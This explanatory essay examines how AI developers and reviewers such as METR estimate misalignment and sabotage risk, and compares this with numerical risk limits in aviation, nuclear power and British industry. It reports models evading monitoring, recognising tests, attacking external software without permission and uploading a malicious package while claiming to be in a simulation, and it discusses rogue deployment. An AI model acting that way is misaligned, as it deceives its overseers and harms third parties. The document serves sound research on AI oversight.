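In August, Anthropic defined the risk as the total catastrophic harm expected from misalignment despite safeguards. It divided this harm by whether someone deliberately builds the misalignment into a model or it emerges by itself. For misalignment that emerges by itself, Anthropic listed the main ways a model could cause a catastrophe and argued that any others added little risk.

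It then distinguished three types of naturally emerging misalignment. Known misalignment is behaviour that the company has reason to think exists. Unknown misalignment can be pervasive, appearing across a broad range of situations, or context-dependent, appearing only in circumstances narrow enough for tests to miss. For each type, the expected harm is

chance that it exists × harm if it does × share of that harm that safeguards miss

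Anthropic's judgements of these factors were roughly:

| Type of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Harm if it exists | Share that safeguards miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Low, combined with harm | Low, combined with chance | Low |

Anthropic has already seen its models break rules to complete tasks, so its case for accepting this known misalignment depends on the harm being limited. Its case for accepting the risk of pervasive misalignment depends almost entirely on such misalignment not existing. If severe misalignment were widespread and still unknown, it would already have escaped the company's checks, so there would be less reason to trust the safeguards. Mowshowitz rejects even Anthropic's cautious claim that the safeguards would be somewhat likely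 to prevent a catastrophe in that case.

The formula is true by definition and doesn't supply any of the values, but it shows which judgements the conclusion depends on. Nearly all of them depend on a further claim that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to misbehave on purpose without Anthropic's checks revealing it. If this claim is right, the absence of evidence for severe misalignment is a good reason to think there is none. Otherwise, that absence is weak evidence, and Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail too.

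The claim rests on tests in which the models performed poorly at disguising their actions and at reasoning without writing their thoughts down. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now, but asks how a company that missed 141,006 runs with open internet access can be sure it would notice. The comparison is imperfect, because the internet access was a fault in the test environment and Anthropic had monitoring aimed specifically at misbehaviour. But the access should have been easier to find than sabotage hidden by a model, since nobody was trying to conceal it.

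Anthropic rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", not "very low". Mowshowitz also points out that the overall rating could therefore never have been better than "low", since the total risk can't be smaller than one of its parts. He is inclined to call the risk "medium", although he agrees that a catastrophe in the near term is unlikely.

### What the words mean in numbers

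Anthropic hasn't tied "very low" or "low" to any probability. In August, it wrote that its staff had no consensus on a specific likelihood for the danger of AI automating research. The closest it has come to a number is a severity threshold from February, when it said it was prioritizing sabotage that could make a global catastrophe at least 1.5 times as likely as it would otherwise be.

Suppose the sabotage would raise the chance of such a catastrophe by five percentage points, from 10% to 15%. A model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of carrying out the sabotage would then add 5 in 100,000 to that chance. Readers might disagree about whether this is very low or, with eight billion people in mind, unacceptable.

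Leaving out numbers avoids false precision, but it makes the rating hard to use. No one can compare "low" with a limit of 1 in 10,000, or put it into the formulas that weigh a month's delay against a reduction in risk. A rating of "low" is also hard to prove wrong later. A range such as "between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000" would at least show readers how uncertain the company was.

### What outside reviewers found

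METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's assessment of Opus 4.6 with access to an unredacted version and answers to more than two dozen questions. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, it agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It was less satisfied with the argument:

| Anthropic's claim about Opus 4.6 | METR's view | Quality of the reasoning |
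|---|---|---|
| Its usual training is relatively unlikely to produce dangerous, consistent goals | Mostly agrees | Significant issues |
| Its assessment found no evidence of such goals | Agrees | Sufficient |
| The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals | Uncertain | Significant issues |
| Limits on its abilities make ambitious harm very difficult | Agrees | Significant issues |

METR's uncertainty about hidden goals matters most, because Anthropic's August argument depends on much the same point. METR's two main objections were that the model might behave better when it recognises a test, and that Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on the model's abilities and relied mainly on a small survey of its own employees. METR would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

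METR (2026) was more critical of the February section on automated research, concluding that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its rating of "very low" for that risk. It found that the employee survey was again too small and its questions too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR agreed with the rating only because later evidence, including its own tests, indicated that Opus 4.6 couldn't do the work. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. After Anthropic proposed revisions, METR kept its verdict in an updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

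METR also did its own risk assessment, studying the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. It asked whether AI agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", in which they would run without anyone's knowledge or permission. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but couldn't make it very hard to shut down. It expected this to change substantially within months.

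Outside reviews have their own weaknesses. The four companies in the METR study could withdraw without anyone announcing it, and could remove non-public information about themselves. METR depends on good relations with developers, and says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. Its reviews are still the best available check on the companies' own ratings. Anthropic published its August report without one, although the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested one.

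### What OpenAI and Google publish

OpenAI publishes extensive test results but no overall rating like Anthropic's. In its *Frontier Governance Framework* from May 2026, OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control, but the framework instead sets out three tiers of model ability. A model reaches the second tier when it works about as well as a human expert on long tasks and can reliably evade detection across a variety of tests. OpenAI assigns no probability of catastrophe to any tier and describes most of the loss-of-control scale as exploratory.

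An internal advisory group at OpenAI reviews the evidence on a model's abilities and safeguards, judges how much risk remains, and advises the company's leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. For GPT-6 Astra, the public could read that serious flags had fallen by about half, but not what this implied for the chance of a disaster. The evidence was also mixed. OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was better aligned than its predecessor but harder to monitor, because it had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning and was less likely to include anything incriminating.

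Google takes a similar approach. Its Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels", including levels for the kind of reasoning a model would need to undermine human control. When Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it tested the model's stealth and awareness of its own situation, and concluded that the model hadn't reached those levels. This supports a claim that the model couldn't do certain harmful things, but Google, like OpenAI, didn't convert that claim into a probability of catastrophe.

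Anthropic's approach is the most useful of the three for deciding how much risk to accept, because it covers abilities, behaviour and safeguards together and ends in a judgement that others can dispute. OpenAI's figures are more precise but narrower in scope.

### Forecasts for the whole field

Forecasts of AI catastrophe usually give probabilities much higher than the word "low" suggests. In September 2025, Dario Amodei gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly" with AI. Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, put the chance of annihilation at 20% in February 2025. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in April 2025 that AI had a 10–20% chance of taking over. Experts in the study by Saeri and colleagues gave an average estimate of about 9% for misalignment over five years, assuming sensible precautions.

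These figures are personal judgements about different outcomes. "Really badly" could include a dictatorship that uses AI to stay in power, which wouldn't be an accident. Company leaders also have no obvious incentive to be accurate, since a high figure can make their product seem powerful and a low one can make it seem safe.

Amodei's 25% forecast is still striking because he also helps decide whether Anthropic's Risk Reports are adequate. The forecast and the company's "low" rating can both be correct, because the rating covers only the harm that Anthropic's existing models might cause through misalignment, while the forecast covers every developer, all future models and several kinds of disaster.

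Suppose today's models have a 0.01% chance of causing a catastrophe in the next six months, and that this chance doubles every six months as models become more capable and people rely on them more. The total chance is then 0.03% over the first year and about 10% over five years, with roughly half of the five-year risk coming from the last six months. Someone could honestly describe the present risk as very low and the risk over five years as alarming.

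If the forecasts are roughly right, the ratings for individual models should rise over time unless safeguards improve as quickly as abilities. One increase from "very low" to "low" is consistent with that pattern but is too little evidence to confirm it. Because "low" isn't defined numerically, it is compatible with almost any forecast.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

A very small risk estimate is only as reliable as the reasoning that produced it. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg set out the problem with a simple formula. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the safety argument is sound, then

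P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The total risk of a catastrophe is the sum of two parts. The first is the risk if the safety argument is sound, multiplied by the chance that it is sound. The second is the risk if the argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance that it is flawed. A safety assessment usually reports only the risk if its own reasoning is correct. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg made this point about the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Physicists had estimated a chance of disaster so small that an error in their reasoning was far more likely.

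Anthropic's formula for unknown pervasive misalignment can serve as an example, with invented values. Suppose there is a 1% chance that it exists, a 10% chance that it would lead to a catastrophe if nothing stopped it, and a 10% chance that safeguards would fail. Multiplied together, these give a risk of 1 in 10,000. Now suppose there is a 2% chance that the company is wrong about covert capabilities. In that case its clean test results would mean much less and its monitoring would work less well, so the three values might be 20%, 50% and 50%, which give a risk of 5%. The total is

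(0.98 × 0.0001) + (0.02 × 0.05) ≈ 0.0011

or about 11 in 10,000. That is eleven times the original estimate, and about nine tenths of it comes from the 2% chance of being wrong. If better safeguards reduced the original estimate to zero, the total would fall only from 11 to 10 in 10,000. Halving the chance that the central claim is false would cut it to about 6.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg distinguish errors in the underlying theory, in the model built on it and in the calculations. METR's reviews include possible examples of each. METR questioned whether Anthropic was right to look for the origins of misalignment mainly in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour. The assessment of automated research left out partial automation. Other errors were plain mistakes, such as the miscounted survey answer. Anthropic also told METR privately about methodological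 problems that probably made Opus 4.6 look more capable than it was in one set of sabotage experiments. The disclosure made METR slightly less concerned about that result but slightly more suspicious of the other experiments.

An estimate can also be wrong because a safeguard isn't working. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had processed 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months while its filters against biological weapons were off, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company raised its February rating for that risk from "very low" to "low". This was a misuse risk, but assessments of accident risk also rely on safeguards that people believe are running. Within six months, Anthropic had revised one of the four risk ratings in its February report. Four is a tiny sample, but it doesn't support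 treating the chance of a faulty argument as one in a million.

A flawed safety argument doesn't make a catastrophe likely, however. METR rejected Anthropic's evidence on automated research and still agreed with the conclusion. P(X | not A), the risk if the argument fails, is hard to estimate, and people can inflate it to make any technology seem dangerous. For the collider, physicists could check the risk against cosmic rays, which have struck the Earth and other bodies with similar or greater energy for billions of years without destroying them. The closest equivalent for an AI model is months of uneventful use, which is weaker evidence about the stronger model that replaces it. In practice, someone who expects a 25% chance of disaster from AI will probably choose a much higher value for P(X | not A) than someone who expects 0.1%, so their disagreement about AI in general carries over into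 their estimates for a single model.

### Models that recognise tests

Developers have reason to doubt their safety test results because models can sometimes detect that they are being tested. Passing a test is strong evidence of safety only if a dangerous model would probably fail it. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model is dangerous, and a safe model always passes. A pass lowers that chance to about 0.5% if a dangerous model would pass 10% of the time, but only to about 4% if it would detect the test and pass 80% of the time.

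In OpenAI's replay of its employees' coding tasks, Astra's written reasoning showed signs that it recognised a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. After OpenAI excluded every task where either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so openly stated recognition is unlikely to explain the improvement. But the check can't detect recognition that a model doesn't write down, and OpenAI had found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote.

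Recognising a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, the model attacked external software projects without permission. When the instructions ruled out internet access more clearly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated. The institute notes that the results would be much weaker evidence of real-world danger if Astra attacked only when it had correctly concluded that it was in a simulation.

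A real incident with Claude Mythos 5 makes that explanation less reassuring. The model uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that most Python software is installed from, while repeatedly writing that it believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic found clear evidence in the environment that the internet was real, and thought the model's actions were consistent with knowing this. When researchers edited the record to make this more obvious, the model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions.

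Developers can make tests more realistic, though this is hard to do well. In OpenAI's replay, a judging model compared Astra's simulated runs with the originals and picked the simulated run as the real one 42.6% of the time, when random guessing would give 50%. Evidence from actual use avoids much of this difficulty, but developers can collect it only after they have started taking the risk they are trying to estimate.

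## How much risk is too much, and has anyone set a number?

Regulators in aviation, nuclear power and heavy industry have set numerical limits on the risk of disaster they will accept. Researchers have proposed limits for AI, but risk ratings such as Anthropic's "low" don't correspond to any stated probability. The older industries could use numerical limits because they had ways to calculate, at least roughly, whether a design met them.

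| Regulator | Limit or benchmark | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | 1 in 1 billion per flight hour | Each type of failure that could destroy an aircraft |
| US nuclear power | 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year | Severe damage to the reactor core |
| US nuclear power | 1 in 1 million per reactor per year | A large release of radioactive material |
| British health and safety | 1 in 10,000 per year | Death of a member of the public exposed to an industrial risk |
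| British health and safety | 1 in 5,000 per year | An accident that kills 50 or more people at one major site |

### Aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls a failure catastrophic if it would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Such a failure has to be "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects it to happen during the working life of all aircraft of that type. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guide for manufacturers, puts this probability at about one in a billion per flight hour.

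British regulators arrived at that figure while certifying Concorde. They started from the accident record, which showed about one severe accident per million flight hours, and attributed roughly a tenth of those accidents to the aircraft's systems, which gave one in 10 million. They then assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 ways for its systems to fail catastrophically, and divided the one in 10 million equally among them. Both the tenth and the 100 were round guesses. The FAA has kept the limit because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service.

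No manufacturer can fly a billion hours before selling an aircraft, so engineers calculate the probability from the failure rates of the parts. If a component fails once in 100,000 flight hours, and there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that its backup is already broken, the aircraft would lose both about once in a billion hours, as long as no single fault can disable both.

Besides meeting the number, a design must not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. A calculation of one in a billion doesn't count if experience indicates that the failure can happen. Nobody can calculate a meaningful probability of failure for some equipment, such as evacuation lighting and slides, so the FAA requires particular design features instead. Complex systems may also have too many possible states to test exhaustively, so manufacturers can follow a disciplined development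 process, which must be more rigorous when a failure would do more harm. A frontier AI model is more like these cases than like a pump with a known failure rate.

### Nuclear reactors

American regulators licensed nuclear reactors from the 1950s under a standard of "no undue risk", without calculating how much risk they were accepting. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, no method for calculating it existed until the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. Engineers could then identify the combinations of faults that would melt a reactor's core and add up their probabilities.

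The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted its safety goals in 1986, seven years after the accident at Three Mile Island. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. A similar limit applies to cancer deaths among people within ten miles. Because these risks are hard to calculate, in 1990 the commission endorsed a simpler benchmark, a yearly chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 for each reactor. A hundred reactors at exactly that level would average about one such accident a century.

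The NRC didn't turn the benchmark into a licensing rule, because it considered the calculations too uncertain. It used the goals to judge whether its regulations were strict enough, and the benchmark to decide which proposed changes to existing plants mattered most for safety, as NRC (1997) explains. Its 1983 version of the goals left out sabotage because there was no basis for measuring that risk. The commission also recognised that how well people run a plant is vital to safety but hard to quantify.

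Even a clear number can be hard to apply. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but it didn't define "large". Its staff worked on a definition for years and found that any version would be far stricter than the health goals it was supposed to represent. In 1993 the commission let them stop trying to define it.

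### The British duty to keep reducing risk

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) divides risks into unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable. Its 2001 report *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* sets the upper limit of tolerable risk at a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, who have the risk imposed on them. A yearly risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable for both groups. HSE could compare these figures with death records, and it found that the upper limits "rarely bite". Construction workers, for example, had a yearly risk of about 1 in 21,000.

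The limit for accidents that kill 50 or more people has a more political origin. Safety experts estimated the risk from the chemical and fuel sites at Canvey Island, on the Thames, and Parliament discussed their reports. After improvements at the sites, ministers decided that the remaining risk was just tolerable, and HSE derived the limit from that decision.

Companies must do more than meet the upper limit. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires them to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, explained how inspectors applied this duty to sites with major accident hazards. A company had to ask what more it could do and why it hadn't done it. It could reject a sensible measure only if the cost was grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

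HSE valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008, and one suggested upper limit on what a company should have to spend was ten times the benefit. A measure that prevented 0.2 expected deaths over a plant's lifetime would then be worth £330,000, but a company close to the unacceptable region might have to spend up to £3.3 million on it. One advantage of this rule for AI is that a developer could apply much of it without a precise estimate of the total risk. The developer would still have to explain why it hadn't monitored a model more closely or tested it for another month.

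### When everyone is at risk

Limits on individual risk give strange results for a global catastrophe. If an accident would kill everyone, each person's risk of dying from it equals the probability of the accident. The British limit of 1 in 10,000 a year would permit 800,000 expected deaths a year in a world of eight billion people. Even the "broadly acceptable" level of 1 in a million would permit 8,000.

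Regulators therefore set separate limits for accidents that kill many people at once. Inspectors sometimes extend HSE's limit for 50-death accidents to other death tolls by assuming that an accident ten times as deadly should be ten times as rare. Applying the same assumption to eight billion deaths gives a limit of about 1 in 800 billion a year. This suggests how strict a consistent rule would be, but it isn't British policy on extinction, because HSE intended its criterion only for major industrial sites.

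Scientists had to make such a judgement in 1942, while planning the first atomic bomb. The physicist Edward Teller asked whether the explosion could set off a fusion reaction in the air and burn the whole atmosphere. His colleague Hans Bethe calculated that it almost certainly couldn't. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a report in 1946, a year after the Trinity test. They found that a reaction would lose energy faster than it produced it, but recommended further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

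After interviewing Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, the novelist Pearl Buck wrote in 1959 that he would have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. In her account, the calculated chance was slightly lower. Bethe rejected this in 1976, saying that ignition was impossible, not a matter of probability. Compton's memoir describes a stricter condition, that nobody should build the bombs without firmly concluding that they couldn't ignite the air or the sea.

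If Buck's version is right, Compton was willing to accept about 7,000 expected deaths among the 2.3 billion people then alive. Nobody outside a small, secret group had any say in this. Later writers have quoted three in a million as if it were the calculated risk, though in Buck's version it was the limit Compton would accept.

Particle physicists faced a similar question in 1999, before a new collider opened at Brookhaven in New York. Some people feared that it could create "strangelets", hypothetical particles that might convert the Earth into a different form of matter. Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz used evidence from cosmic rays to argue that the probability of a catastrophe was below 2 in 100 million. Another group, which reviewed the risk for Brookhaven, derived several bounds of its own and gave theoretical reasons to rule out a disaster.

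Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, argued in a 2004 article that such bounds were not reassuring by themselves. With six billion people alive, a bound of 2 in 100 million allowed up to 120 expected deaths, and the Brookhaven reviewers' most cautious bound allowed up to 60,000. Few laboratories would get permission for an experiment expected to kill 120 people. Kent calculated that the yearly risk would have to be below about 1 in a million billion to be consistent with ordinary radiation policy, even without counting future generations.

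Kent was right that physicists had treated a small probability as acceptable without multiplying it by what was at stake. But his criticism didn't show that the collider was dangerous. The bounds were the highest risks that the cosmic-ray evidence couldn't exclude, and the theoretical arguments implied a much lower risk. Kent's limit doesn't apply directly to AI, because a collider mainly produces knowledge, while advanced AI might also prevent many deaths.

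### Limits on risk and limits on ability

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) is the most developed proposal for AI, but it doesn't set a number. It compares two kinds of limit. A risk threshold limits how likely and how severe a harm may be, whereas a capability threshold limits what a model may be able to do before its developer has to add safeguards. A risk threshold concerns the harm itself, but developers can test capabilities much more reliably than they can estimate risk.

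They therefore recommend using both. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out which abilities would push the risk above that level, and set its capability thresholds there. Suppose, with invented figures, that the limit is a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe a year. The company thinks there is a 1% chance that its model would attempt serious sabotage, a 1% chance that monitoring would miss the attempt, and a 10% chance that a missed attempt would lead to catastrophe. Multiplying these gives 1 in 100,000, which is exactly the limit.

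If the next model could evade monitoring 10% of the time, the risk would be ten times too high. The company would therefore set its capability threshold below that level of evasion skill and require better safeguards for any model above the threshold. Staff could then test each new model for that skill without estimating the whole risk again. But if the original 1% estimate for attempted sabotage was wrong, the threshold would be wrong too.

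Koessler and colleagues think risk estimates are still too unreliable to decide alone whether a release goes ahead. Exceeding a risk threshold might instead require a company to inform its board or a regulator, or to run deeper tests. They also point out that a limit is of little use until someone defines what it covers. American regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch, and later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. An AI company that set a separate limit for each danger could likewise meet every limit while its total risk rose with each danger it added to the list.

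Copying a limit from another industry wouldn't settle how much risk to accept either. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the acceptable yearly probability ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Most regulators seem to have borrowed their figures from one another, and few have systematically compared costs and benefits. Koessler and colleagues think AI may need such a comparison because its benefits could be unusual.

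Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, have recommended specific thresholds for eight kinds of AI risk, including deception by models and their ability to act autonomously. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) describe an intolerable-risk threshold as a measurable point at which a dangerous scenario becomes possible. This is closer to a limit on ability than to a maximum probability. They want thresholds to include a safety margin for uncertainty, and governments, universities and civil society to help set them. They also want developers' plans to include the option of not releasing a model that approaches a threshold.

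Setting a threshold well below the point of danger provides a safety margin, but it will sometimes hold back a harmless model. That seems reasonable when the harm would be irreversible and tests can miss what a model is able to do. Whether the margin is too large or too small depends on how much risk is acceptable, which the Berkeley proposal does not specify.

### What one in 100 million would require

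In December 2025, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, asked AI companies to prove that they could reduce the yearly risk of losing control to one in 100 million. He was commenting on an assessment of the companies by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, and he described the figure as in line with the requirements for nuclear reactors. It is a hundred times stricter than the American guideline for a large radioactive release, but losing control of AI could be far worse than any reactor accident. If it killed all eight billion people, a yearly risk of one in 100 million would still mean 80 expected deaths a year.

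Suppose a developer releases five models a year and must keep its total risk within Russell's limit. If it divides the allowance equally, each model can have a risk of no more than 1 in 500 million in its first year. Older models still in use would also need a share, and if the limit applied to the whole industry, each company would get only part of it.

The harder requirement comes from the chance that the safety argument itself is wrong. Suppose that whenever it is, the model has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe within a year. The argument would then have to be at least this reliable:

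| Yearly limit for the developer | Limit for each of five models | Highest acceptable chance that the safety argument is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 2,500 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 250,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 in 500 million | 1 in 25 million |

Present safety arguments are far less reliable than that, even for the loosest limit, as Anthropic's revised rating for biological weapons suggests. Today's models may still be within Russell's limit. If a model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, one remains very unlikely even when the safety argument is wrong, which makes the requirement much easier to meet. But developers lose that protection as models become more capable, and Russell's limit would then amount to a ban until someone finds a much stronger way to demonstrate safety. Russell would probably accept that consequence, since he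 puts the burden of proof on the companies.

### What experts and the public would accept

Experts broadly support having limits but don't trust them enough to follow them automatically. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues, from Oxford and other institutions, invited 379 specialists from government, business, universities and civil society to respond to 98 statements. In September and October 2024, 166 of them responded to some or all of the statements. The researchers scored the answers from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement).

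| Statement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Companies may understate risks to stay within a threshold | 1.44 |
| There should be a threshold for unacceptable risk | 1.25 |
| Reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking | 1.23 |
| Risk thresholds should inform decisions about deployment | 1.22 |
| Thresholds should be numbers or ranges of numbers | 0.62 |
| Exceeding a risk threshold should trigger a strict rule, such as no deployment | 0.00 |
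| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The respondents preferred panels that included governments, companies, researchers and people affected by the risks. They gave almost equal, moderate support to setting limits through expert opinion, comparisons with other industries and cost-benefit analysis. Schuett and colleagues didn't ask whether thresholds were a good idea, and they acknowledge that this may have made thresholds seem desirable. They also didn't ask for a maximum probability of catastrophe, so the survey can't show whether the experts would accept 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a billion.

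There is less evidence about what the public would accept. The Oxford researchers also held a public consultation, but only 45 people chose to respond to the announcement on a policy website, and the six questions were about types of threshold and how to apply them. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute polled 2,000 American adults, and 64% thought developers shouldn't build superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. Many people evidently want a high standard of proof, but "proven safe" could mean anything from agreement among experts to odds of one in a billion.

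The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues used a better design in a survey published in 1978. They asked 76 people, members of an Oregon civic organisation and their spouses, about 30 activities and technologies, including cars and nuclear power. For each one, participants could accept the present risk or state how many times safer it would have to be. They considered many existing risks too high. Researchers running a similar survey about AI would need a much larger and more representative sample, and would have to tell participants how uncertain the present risk is. They should also ask about benefits and delay, since someone might reject a 1% risk in exchange for cheaper software but accept it for a cure for cancer.

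Regulators have sometimes avoided such questions by looking at the risks people take in everyday life. The experts in the Oxford survey were, on average, neutral about using this method for AI (−0.02). The method is especially weak for a global catastrophe, because people choose everyday risks such as driving to work and can change their minds, but nobody can opt out of a disaster that affects everyone.

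### Whether a number would help

Without a record of AI catastrophes or a good understanding of why models fail, a company could announce a risk of 1 in 100,000 when the evidence was equally consistent with 1 in 1,000. The number would look scientific and might discourage people from questioning the judgement behind it. Nuclear regulators could study pumps, valves and power cuts individually, but they still had similar worries, so they used their benchmark to support professional judgement rather than replace it.

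A limit also gives companies a reason to produce a low estimate. If a company can release a model with an estimated risk of 1 in 100,000 but not 1 in 10,000, staff under pressure can adjust a few uncertain assumptions until the estimate is low enough. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each step of the estimate to different assessors, some of them from outside the company. In the earlier example, one group could estimate how likely a model is to attempt sabotage and another how often monitoring would miss it. This would make it harder for either group to steer the final result. A regulator could also check the estimates or make its own.

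The main reply to these objections is that companies and regulators accept some level of risk whether or not they name a limit. A company that releases a model it believes has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe has shown that it will accept at least that much risk. The nuclear regulators who approved reactors before 1975 also accepted a risk, though they hadn't calculated it. Setting a limit in advance at least makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing the estimate, that the risk was acceptable all along.

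This reply is right about responsibility, but it doesn't show that a number would improve decisions. If the estimate is little better than a guess, applying a limit strictly could block a safe model or approve a dangerous one. How a limit should be used depends on how far the estimate is from it. Nobody can reliably tell a risk of 1 in 100,000 from one of 1 in 200,000, so near the limit the decision has to rest on safeguards, further tests and the British question of what more the company could reasonably do. But a company whose own staff think the risk might be 1 in 100 doesn't need a precise estimate to know that the risk is far above any limit regulators apply to comparable disasters.

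## What do company safety policies say about the risk a company will accept?

Company safety policies rarely set a maximum probability of catastrophe. Most describe what a dangerous model could do, what safeguards it would need, and who decides whether those safeguards are good enough. Developers call a published policy of this kind a safety framework.

For example, a company that fears sabotage by its models might set a capability threshold for how well a model can evade the company's monitoring. It then chooses a safeguard for models above the threshold, such as human review of every change they make to important code. When tests suggest that a new model has crossed the threshold, senior staff check whether the safeguard works and decide whether to continue. If they continue, the company accepts whatever risk remains.

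A framework's strictness depends largely on what the company must do if the safeguard isn't ready. Anthropic originally promised to pause, but withdrew that promise in February 2026.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards for more capable models. If a model became capable enough to need the next level's safeguards before they were ready, Anthropic would pause training or hold back the release.

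The threat of a pause was meant to speed up safety work. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by someone who developed the idea with METR in 2023, describes the aim as a "forcing function". If a company can't train its next model until it has certain safeguards, everyone who wants that model has a reason to help build them.

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic still committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". It never gave a probability for "acceptable". In practice, Anthropic treated a risk as acceptable if the model had the safeguards required for its capability level.

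Anthropic had already loosened some details. In October 2024 it extended the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led staff to put frequency ahead of quality. It also stopped automatically requiring stronger safeguards when a model showed early signs that it could copy itself and survive unaided. Anthropic admitted at the time that it had broken the letter of its first policy in several small ways. One round of tests was three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for getting a model to perform at its best. In one area, the company hadn't designed its tests to establish the safety margin it had promised, which was supposed to cover a sixfold increase in scale.

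Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, which seems right for models of that time. In several cases, though, it changed the rule rather than its practice. That is sensible when a rule is badly written, but it also shows how easily a company can revise a limit it set for itself.

### Why Anthropic withdrew it

Anthropic (2026) explained the rewrite when it published version 3.0 on 24 February. It thought the old policy had worked in some respects. The policy had pushed the company to build better filters against biological weapons, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months. Anthropic had begun using ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 and considered the burden reasonable.

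It gave three reasons to expect the next levels to be different. The thresholds had proved ambiguous, because tests could no longer show that a model was clearly below one but couldn't show that it was above one either. Governments had done less than Anthropic had hoped, and political attention had shifted toward competitiveness and growth. Some safeguards for more capable models might also be impossible for one company to achieve. For example, the research organisation RAND had described a level of security that could stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

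Anthropic could have kept the promise by defining the higher levels so loosely that it was certain to meet them, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, supports that choice in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* because it thinks honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company wouldn't follow. GovAI also worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

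The ambiguity of the thresholds is a weak reason for dropping the promise. When Anthropic was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the stricter safeguards anyway, and it could have kept doing so. Its main argument is that if one company pauses while less careful competitors continue, the world may end up less safe. But Anthropic gave up the promise in anticipation of this situation, which it wrote "has not yet arisen".

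Anthropic withdrew its promise as the promise was becoming more likely to constrain the company. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 didn't cross the old policy's threshold for automating AI research, but added that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule this out with confidence.

### What replaced the promise

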